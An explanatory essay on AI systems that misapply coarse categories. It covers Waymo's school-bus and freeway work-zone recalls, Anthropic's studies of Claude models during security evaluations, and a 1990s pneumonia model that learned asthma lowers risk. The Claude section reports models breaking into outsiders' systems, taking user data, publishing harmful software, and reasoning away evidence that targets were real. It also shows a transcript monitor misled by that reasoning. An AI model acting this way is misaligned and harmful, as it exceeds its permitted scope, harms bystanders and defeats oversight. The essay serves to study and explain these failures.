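More incidents followed, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the new software. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, and the inquiry is not a finding against the company.

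School districts counted more violations than the 12 citations in the recall filing. The Austin district documented 19, and in one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six. Some of these violations may have had other causes, since Waymo's count includes only citations that it linked to this fault. A week after Waymo finished the update, an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it would keep its cars off the road while Austin's children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

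At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out.

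A finer category would not have prevented this, because the system already had a separate one for a school bus with active signals, as its question shows. Its confidence was evidently too low to apply that category without human help, even on a clear day, and the person it asked gave the wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, four before the Waymo car and one after it.

These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has been looking into other incidents in Austin. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one on 25 March, four months after the fix for the priority-vehicle rule. Either the fix was incomplete or the cars fail at school buses for other reasons too.

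### Moving onto freeways

Waymo made a much more visible change in November 2025, when it began offering the public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, as Fox News reported. This widened the scope of the service, since paying passengers could now travel without a driver on a new kind of road. Freeways are more regular than city streets in most respects, with no crossings and no oncoming traffic in the same lanes, but work zones make them less regular. A lane that is open on the map may be closed on the road, with only some cones and signs to show it, and traffic approaches at high speed.

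Waymo described the first known entries into closed work zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the count for the autumn from a later filing:

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | A car in Phoenix passed ramp closure signs and entered a planned work zone |
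| 19 April | 5 | Five more cars in Phoenix did the same |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered closed lanes |

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff responded to closures. After the May entries, it restricted freeway driving again until it could find and correct the causes. On 8 June, it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

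In its June remedy, Waymo changed the software to recognise freeway work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in work zones, made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one, and took steps to identify planned work zones in advance. If Waymo already knows that a lane will be closed, the car does not have to work this out from cones and signs. This helps whichever part of the software was at fault, but only when the closure has been announced.

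Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

### California's order

The entries resumed in the autumn. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active work zone on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, police were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake the patrol cars and drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down.

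On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV cited the cars' repeated entries into active work zones and said that earlier corrective measures had not stopped them. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably handle work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has set no timetable.

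Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, although the order applied only in California. The company kept operating on ordinary streets and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Cars there stopped for an officer's signal but did not always stay stopped. Rivers puts each recall at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had fixed the hand-signal fault before it filed that recall. At the end of November, it was still working on a lasting fix for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

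The hand-signal fault resembles the school-bus fault because in both cases a car stopped correctly and then drove on too soon. The failure during the traffic break may have been a problem of categories. A patrol car moving slowly to hold traffic back looks much like any other slow vehicle, which a car may normally overtake. If Waymo's software treated the two alike, that would explain why the car tried to pass, but no public document establishes that it did.

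### Waymo's testing and its safety record

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo expands in stages, with trials on a closed course followed by phased testing on public roads. A spokesperson said its cars had been driving on California's highways for years before the public could ride in them there.

Even years of ordinary driving may include few closures of any particular kind. It would help to know how many closed lanes the cars met in those years, how the cones and signs were arranged, and what the cars did. Testing with a specialist at the wheel can also hide a fault. If the specialist takes over as the car drifts towards a row of cones, the car never enters the work zone, and the fault is found only if someone later works out what the software would have done.

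Waymo also defends its overall record, saying its cars' rate of serious crashes is 95% lower than that of human drivers and their rate of crashes that cause injury is 82% lower. If those figures are right, they are a strong argument against taking the cars off the road altogether, because the human drivers who replaced them would injure many more people. Waymo described the recent episodes as "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the entry on Route 101 caused no collision or injury. In *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, about the June recall, the company called work zones "an area of improvement".

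The crash figures come from Waymo, and they cannot show the faults described here. Neither the 12 citations nor the closed-lane entries reported in November involved a collision, so they did not affect the crash rate. The figures also combine all of the cars' driverless miles, which can hide a danger confined to closed lanes or school buses that are loading, just as the X-ray scores hid the patients without chest drains. Waymo may be far safer than human drivers overall and still have a serious fault in one kind of situation. The DMV's order is consistent with this, since it takes the cars off freeways and leaves them on city streets.

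A good record so far is also weak evidence about rare but very severe events. A car may drive through work zones at speed many times without harm before it encounters a worker on foot.

### Evidence that would settle the cause

Waymo said its cars may have entered the work zones because the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, because it failed to recognise the work zone, or both. Waymo was more definite about the April entries in Phoenix, writing that the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs and drove past them. It left both explanations open for the seven entries in May.

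The two explanations can be hard to tell apart from outside. When a car needs to avoid a hazard ahead, an empty lane beside it is normally a good place to go, and a closed lane is often empty. The car will therefore move into a closed lane if it cannot distinguish closed lanes from open ones, or if it recognises the closure but gives it too little weight.

Waymo's flood recall of May 2026, which covered 3,791 vehicles, is a clearer example. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be impassable and slowed down instead of stopping.

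Failing to recognise a work zone does not prove that a category is too coarse. The software may have a good category for closed lanes and miss one because a lorry hid the sign. A coarse category would cause consistent errors, such as treating every lane with widely spaced cones as open.

None of the filings describes what the networks represented at the time, so a coarse category remains an inference. Waymo could test it with its own recordings and a simulator:

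| Test | If the distinction was missing | If the distinction was outweighed |
|---|---|---|
| Look up how the software had classified the lane when the car entered it | As open | As closed |
| Replay the entry with the closure signs and cones removed | The car behaves exactly as before | The car moves over sooner or more readily |
| Replay a school bus stop with the bus's signals switched off | The estimate that the car is blocking the bus stays the same | The estimate rises |

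The replays test causes by changing one thing and keeping the rest of the scene the same. For the school bus fault, Waymo could also run the old and new prediction methods on the same recordings and see which estimates crossed the threshold for moving off. It could then replace the loading school bus with a city bus in the same position. If the car's estimate barely changed, the rule about priority vehicles was not distinguishing between the two buses.

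If the software had classified a closed lane as open, Waymo could train probes on the network's representations of many closed and open lanes. The results would show whether retraining a late stage might be enough, or whether Waymo would need to retrain the whole network or give the car better information, such as a list of planned closures.

Investigators may eventually obtain some of this evidence. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) was meant to establish how widespread the school bus incidents were, which would not by itself explain them. The agency's November 2026 inquiry will try to determine what caused the incidents that happened after the fix. The NTSB also intends to establish a probable cause for the Austin incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

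## Claude in security exercises: reachable systems treated as permitted targets

Outsiders cannot test what Waymo's networks represent, but a developer can restart its own model from any point in a recorded failure and change the model's input. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, did this in 2026 after several of them broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. When asked, one of the models usually answered that its target was a real company. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model attacked, but adding a notice that denied access had a large effect.

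### Capture-the-flag exercises

A capture-the-flag exercise is a hacking puzzle. The organisers hide secret information, called the flag, on a computer, and the player has to break in and find it. Security professionals practise this way, and AI developers use the same puzzles to measure a model's hacking skills before releasing it. The model receives a fictional story, perhaps about an employee of an invented company, and a machine to attack. The organisers don't prescribe a method, so a player who gets stuck should look for another way in.

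Organisers usually seal these exercises off from the internet, so the model can reach only machines that they put there, and breaking into those machines harms nobody. Unless the organisers declare some machines off limits, the reachable machines are the same as the permitted ones, and a model can treat every machine it reaches as a permitted target without making a mistake.

In four evaluations built by Irregular, an outside company, the models could reach systems that were not permitted targets. A misconfiguration had left the evaluations connected to the internet, so the reachable machines included many that belonged to people with no part in the exercise. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access and did not list which systems they were allowed to attack.

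Nobody chose this change in scope. Fitting the warehouse robot's arm and opening Waymo's service to freeways were deliberate decisions, and the people who made them could have checked the system's categories first. Anthropic and Irregular did not know that the exercises were open, so they had no reason to check.

### Four incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

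| Model | What it did | How it described the systems in its written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company's service in four separate runs and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
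| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |

Each of the seven runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. As is standard in tests of hacking skill, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic builds into its public products. Anthropic found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden what they did or pursued any goal except the flag. It thinks all 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's software belonged to security companies, which install new software to inspect it.

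### Opus 4.7 and the real company

The fictional company in Opus 4.7's exercise had almost the same name as a real one. After about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, the model came across the real company's service on the internet and broke into it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user's account. The model described the website and its users as real in its written reasoning, the text that a model produces before each action.

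The researchers then paused the transcript at many points during the attack and inserted questions. The model answered yes 89% of the time when asked whether the target was a real operating company, and 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation to access the system. For both questions, it was unsure the rest of the time.

A third question was about what the system was. On average, the model gave a 27% probability that the organisers had built it for the exercise, 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with them, and 25% that it belonged to an unrelated company. If there was a one in four chance that the model was attacking a bystander, as it estimated, the attack was worth making only if harm to a bystander counted for less than three times as much as progress in the exercise.

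When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it had no permission. This shows that the model could work out the answer from information it already had, but not that it had known this all along, because the question strongly hints at the right answer. When the researchers replayed key moments of the attack without asking anything, the model's reasoning raised ownership and authorisation in only 1.5% of re-runs.

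Answers to questions may not reveal what drives behaviour, so Anthropic also ran causal tests, which it calls resampling:

1. The researchers cut the transcript just before an action of interest.
2. They changed one thing in it, such as the text that the target system had returned.
3. They ran the model from that point many times, and another Claude model played the part of the systems it contacted.
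4. A language model graded whether each re-run contained the action.

The results for Opus 4.7 were as follows:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past access controls | Any action against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the target's system denying access | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
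| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages all match fractions of 48, so each row probably comes from 48 re-runs or a multiple of that. With 48, the counts would be 33, 32, 11 and 0. A sample of that size could be too small to show a moderate effect of the registration record, but the effect of the notice is far too large to be chance.

Opus 4.7's actions therefore depended on the distinction between permitted and forbidden, and hardly at all on the distinction between real and simulated. The registration record added little, since the model already called the company real and this did not lead it to stop. But the model used the distinction between permitted and forbidden only when someone had put it in writing. Otherwise, it repeatedly reasoned that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company from the exercise network and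 the company had the right name.

These experiments don't separate the two grounds. The researchers could have done so by giving the real company a different name and leaving it just as reachable. If the attacks had continued at the same rate, the model would have been treating reachability alone as permission. The notice and the operator's note are instructions as well as evidence, so a model trained to obey prohibitions might stop on reading one without having any general category of systems that belong to someone else.

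The early version of Opus 4.6 is a simpler case because its mistake did not involve a shared name. It accidentally made its own target unreachable, then broke into an outsider's machine that it could reach. In its reasoning passages, it never called the environment simulated or questioned whether it had permission. It described the systems as belonging to the exercise in 87% of the passages, and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in about 1%. When asked, it always claimed to be authorised. Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as closely as the others and did no resampling on it.

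### Mythos 5 and the evidence it explained away

Mythos 5's plan for finding its flag required publishing harmful software in a public library that programmers install Python packages from. Early in the run, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as a sign that the environment was staged.

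To test whether the model could recognise the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece separately, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as likely to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It had called 72% part of the simulation and had not commented on the rest. The comparison is a little unfair because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original did not. But even if every case without a comment were counted as real, the original's share would be only 28%.

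As the run went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers interrupted the run at many points to ask about this. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the software, around action 1,400. When a run gets too long, a program replaces the earlier part with a summary. After the second such replacement, the figure rose sharply to about 40%, which suggests that the model's own accumulated text had been keeping it low.

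Its answers also varied with factors irrelevant to the truth. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers ordinarily and in 27% when the question described the reply as a private note that the operators would not read. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to between 1% and 2% when asked this question.

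In the resampling tests, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan and made the surroundings look more real. The share of re-runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Evidence that the surroundings were fake didn't change the 45% figure either. In one re-run, it wrote that it was looking at either the real library or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

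The model stopped publishing the software by its original route only when a line of text stated outright that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of the re-runs with this line, it searched for a simulated place to publish instead.

This pattern could arise if the model used a coarse category, sorting its surroundings into "proven real" and "everything else" and attacking in the second case. It would then treat an environment that is 88% likely to be real the same way as a known simulation. This does no harm in sealed exercises, where nothing is real, and it would explain why strong evidence changed what the model said but only certainty changed what it did. Anthropic did not test this explanation, and the results would be much the same if the model's stated views had little influence on its actions.

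Timing also mattered when Anthropic inserted a reminder from the user that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. It never stopped without a reminder. The distinction between permitted and forbidden could thus guide Mythos 5's behaviour as well, but the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing soon outweighed it.

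### Reading the model's internal numbers

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 represented its surroundings as real while writing that they were fake. Anthropic used two tools that turn the numbers inside the network into words.

An autoencoder is a system trained to compress data and then rebuild the original from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed version is ordinary text. The researchers give the NLA the representation from one point in the model's work, and it returns a paragraph describing what that representation contains.

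The template lens, or T-lens, deals with one word at a time. To make a template for "perhaps", researchers collect the representations that occur just before that word in a large body of text and average them. They then measure how closely a representation from the incident resembles the average. A close match suggests that the model's internal state is like the state that usually leads to "perhaps", even if the model writes something else.

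Both tools picked up faint signs of doubt that the environment was simulated. Words of uncertainty such as "probably" scored high on the T-lens at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Of the 234 actions in the transcript that explicitly referred to the environment as simulated, 44 (19%) had NLA text that contained a statement that something was real, although nothing in the model's nearby writing raised that possibility.

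The researchers also applied the NLA to 2,430 replies in which Mythos 5 had called its actions harmless. In 103 of them, about 4%, the NLA repeatedly described the model as building a justification for continuing.

Anthropic calls this evidence weak, for good reasons. NLAs can confabulate, which means they can fluently describe something that isn't in the numbers. The T-lens scores single words, which are hard to interpret out of context. The signs are also rare, and the 4% could be innocent, because the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated and "building a justification" may only describe that text.

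Even a perfect reading would not show whether Mythos 5 used the distinction between real and simulated surroundings to choose its next action. Like the network trained on five labels, it could have represented the distinction without using it. The resampling tests are better evidence about what affected its actions, but they also have limits. The edited transcripts do not perfectly reproduce the original situation, and each re-run starts from a history in which the model has already gone wrong.

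### Three explanations

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the models' false belief that what they found was part of the simulation. It had told them they had no internet access, and exercises of this kind often contain realistic details. By this account, the setup was more at fault than the models. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its most recent model, an internal research model, had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company.

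The later experiments are evidence against this account. Opus 4.7 called its target real, so it did not hold the false belief, or at least did not state it. The internal research model seems to have stopped by luck. When the researchers replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in 5.5% of re-runs. It backed off in every re-run when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the company was real, and in none when they replaced the company's name with an invented one.

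In September, Anthropic wrote that Claude's statements had not justified such strong claims about what it believed. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 showed both, while Opus 4.7's failure to check its authorisation was mainly reckless.

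How recklessly the models acted depended partly on the choices they had. None of the models in these exercises had a working way to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end its task, failed because of another configuration error, and tried seven more times. The internal research model searched for other machines after its target shut down automatically. Researchers then re-ran the exercise with a command that let the model end an impossible task without penalty. In every re-run, it used the command within four turns of finding the target gone. The warehouse robot likewise did less harm once it could steer around obstacles.

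The third possibility is that a model that practised mostly in sealed environments learned to treat reachable systems as permitted, or uncertain surroundings as simulated, because neither habit caused problems there. This would resemble goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. It would also explain why Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 so rarely asked about permission better than biased reading of the evidence does.

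Anthropic comes close to this when it suggests that its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulated. But it does not establish that training in sealed environments caused the incidents, and it found no single root cause. It looked for training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by claiming that nothing was real, and found them in about 0.025% of the total. In all of them, the model was right about its surroundings. These episodes became rarer as training went on, so training does not seem to have consistently rewarded the excuse.

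That search could not have found the simpler habit of attacking whatever is reachable, because in a sealed exercise this is correct behaviour and the model needs no bad excuse for it. To test for the habit, Anthropic could train two copies of a model on the same exercises, except that one copy's exercises would include some machines that are reachable but forbidden, and compare what the copies do when they find an open path to the internet.

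Anthropic has run a related experiment using training tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible and that reward the model only for accepting failure. It had left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. When it restarted training from an intermediate copy of the model and added more of these tasks, the average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale where 10 is the worst. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same intermediate copy, scored 4.1. Tasks that separate persistence from good behaviour therefore seem to help, much as moving the coin did, although the score measures excuses and not whether the model treats reachable systems as permitted targets.

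Work at OpenAI also suggests that knowing whether a situation is real may matter less than knowing what the task allows. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

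### Newer models and monitors

Anthropic built a simulated version of the failed exercises, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, and only when they had written, correctly, that the environment was fake. That makes the result hard to interpret, because a model might be harmless on the real internet and still behave this way in every safe simulation. The test was also part of a program meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably too high.

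Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, advises a model that suspects a test to "behave as if the consequences may be real", as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). A model that followed this advice would not need to tell simulations from reality, because it would act the same way in both. The newest models do not yet fully follow it. According to cheema, Anthropic's reviewers judged that Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of the audit transcripts they examined, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made those choices better or worse.

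Some safeguards failed in the same way as the models. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reads transcripts for reckless behaviour, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

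A different safeguard, which blocks dangerous actions in one of Anthropic's coding products, would have stopped 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The safeguard is instructed not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise. The attack on the outside organisation looked very much like such an exercise, so the safeguard's category of "exercise activity" was also too coarse.

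Anthropic has since added a check that does not depend on how the model interprets its surroundings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for a model unexpectedly gaining internet access or trying to escape its test environment. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. No findings from that investigation had appeared by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a separate matter and is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5 in July,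 and Anthropic has called the model's behaviour in it severe, according to Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

### A false tip to the police

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed further mistakes on 9 October. Claude models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, used link shorteners to evade limits on a browsing tool, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these mistakes much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal effect on the world.

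One of the forms was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a test that required it to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. On a page about a homicide, it wrote that it might have information because it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

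The test was meant to use live websites, so no misconfiguration was involved. Its instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they did not rule out submitting forms. A shop's search box and a murder inquiry's tip form therefore fell into the same category of forms the model could fill in. Nearly any text is harmless in a search box, but an invented sighting in a tip form could send detectives after the wrong person.

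Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That fits the evaded fees and limits but fits the police tip poorly, because no restriction was blocking the model. The tip looks more like a failure to distinguish a practice form from one that real people act on, although Anthropic has published no experiments on this case comparable to those on Opus 4.7.

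Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. This protects outsiders during tests, but Anthropic will test its models on fewer real websites before the public uses them on the open internet.

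## A pneumonia model whose flaw was found before use

Anthropic learned how its models chose targets only after the models had broken into outsiders' computers. By contrast, a 1990s research project led from Pittsburgh found a dangerous pattern in its medical models before any of them were used on patients. The project found the pattern because one of its programs expressed what it had learned as rules that people could read.

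The project aimed to reduce the cost of treating pneumonia. Many patients with mild cases recover at home, so a model that identified them could help doctors decide whom to admit. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 US hospitals. Each record gave 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma, and noted whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. For every model, fewer than 1.5% of patients died among the roughly 30% of test patients with the lowest predicted risk of death.

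### Risk with treatment and risk without it

Every patient in those records had been treated in hospital. The models therefore estimated how likely a patient was to die under the usual hospital treatment, but a doctor thinking of sending someone home needs to know how likely that person is to die without it:

- estimated: P(death | findings, usual hospital treatment)
- needed: P(death | findings, treatment at home)

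The project used a patient's risk of dying in hospital as a proxy for the risk of dying at home. Cooper and colleagues openly stated their assumption that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That is reasonable for someone with a mild infection but wrong for someone who survives because of hospital treatment. The models put both kinds of patient in the same low-risk category.

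*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Models trained on patient records therefore learned that asthma lowers the risk of death.

Some invented figures for 1,000 patients show why this is accurate and still harmful:

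| | 100 patients with asthma | 900 patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Usual treatment | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Deaths under usual treatment | 5 (5%) | 90 (10%) |
| Deaths if all were sent home | 25 (25%) | 108 (12%) |

A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for patients with asthma and 10% for the others is exactly right as a forecast. A hospital that uses it to plan for next year will expect 95 deaths, and will see 95 if it keeps treating patients as before. But if it sends home the 100 patients with the lowest predicted risk, who are the ones with asthma, 25 of them will die instead of 5, and the total will rise to 115. If it sends home 100 of the others instead, the total will be 97. Hospital care saves 20 lives per 100 patients with asthma and 2 per 100 without, so the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order for deciding whom to send home.

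Testing the model on more hospital records would not have exposed the problem. The project's doctors wanted no more than about 1% of "low risk" patients to die. One of the rule-based models in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) met that standard. Of the 1,521 test patients it classified as low risk, 15 died. But all 1,521 had received hospital care, and Ambrosino and colleagues noted that the model had actually learned the risk of dying in hospital.

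More training data of the same kind would not have helped either. *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) points out that if one kind of patient always gets the same treatment, the data don't show how those patients would fare under any other, and decisions based on guesses about this can be arbitrarily wrong. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would supply the missing outcomes, but Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical because some severely ill people would not get the care they needed.

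In the invented hospital, the forecast would at least fail visibly once patients with asthma began to die at home. Sometimes a harmful forecast comes true instead. If doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, and those patients die for lack of it, the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is about this danger.

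### The rule that gave it away

The rule-learning program produced rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and has enough oxygen in the blood, predict low risk". On one of the project's datasets, it learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk. This rule stood out because it contradicts what doctors know about asthma.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each finding a weight and adds up the weights. The researchers were sure that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because nobody could tell what other patterns might need removing. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive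 treatment and so look safe to send home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the project chose it because anyone could see and change the weight for asthma.

The cause of the pattern is less certain than the pattern. The asthma rule does not appear in either of the 1990s papers, and Caruana, who worked on the original project, and his co-authors don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care. "Asthma" may also be too coarse a category, since the pneumonia records had one yes-or-no entry for both stable asthma and acute attacks. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* examined the two separately in people critically ill with sepsis. Compared with patients without asthma, those with stable asthma had about 0.57 times the odds of dying in intensive care, and those having an acute attack had about 4 times the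 odds.

In some other hospital data, patients with asthma have also died less often than those without it. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found this pattern among COVID-19 patients in Spain, but *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, which combined seven studies from three continents, found no significant difference. Even if stable asthma is harmless in pneumonia, the hospital records could not have shown that these patients would be safe at home.

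### A model made of readable curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, or GA2M. It adds up a separate score for each finding and for a few pairs of findings:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The model learns each function f from the data, and f can be drawn as a graph. The graph can curve freely, whereas ordinary logistic regression allows only straight lines. For a pair of findings, the graph is a heat map, a grid whose colours show the score for each combination. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 findings and 10 for pairs chosen from 1,035 possible pairs.

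To read a graph, a doctor finds the patient's value along the bottom and reads off the score. A positive score raises the predicted risk, and a negative score lowers it. The age score is about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, and one point raises an otherwise average patient's predicted risk of death from 10% to about 23%. Because the model only adds these scores, the graphs show the whole model exactly.

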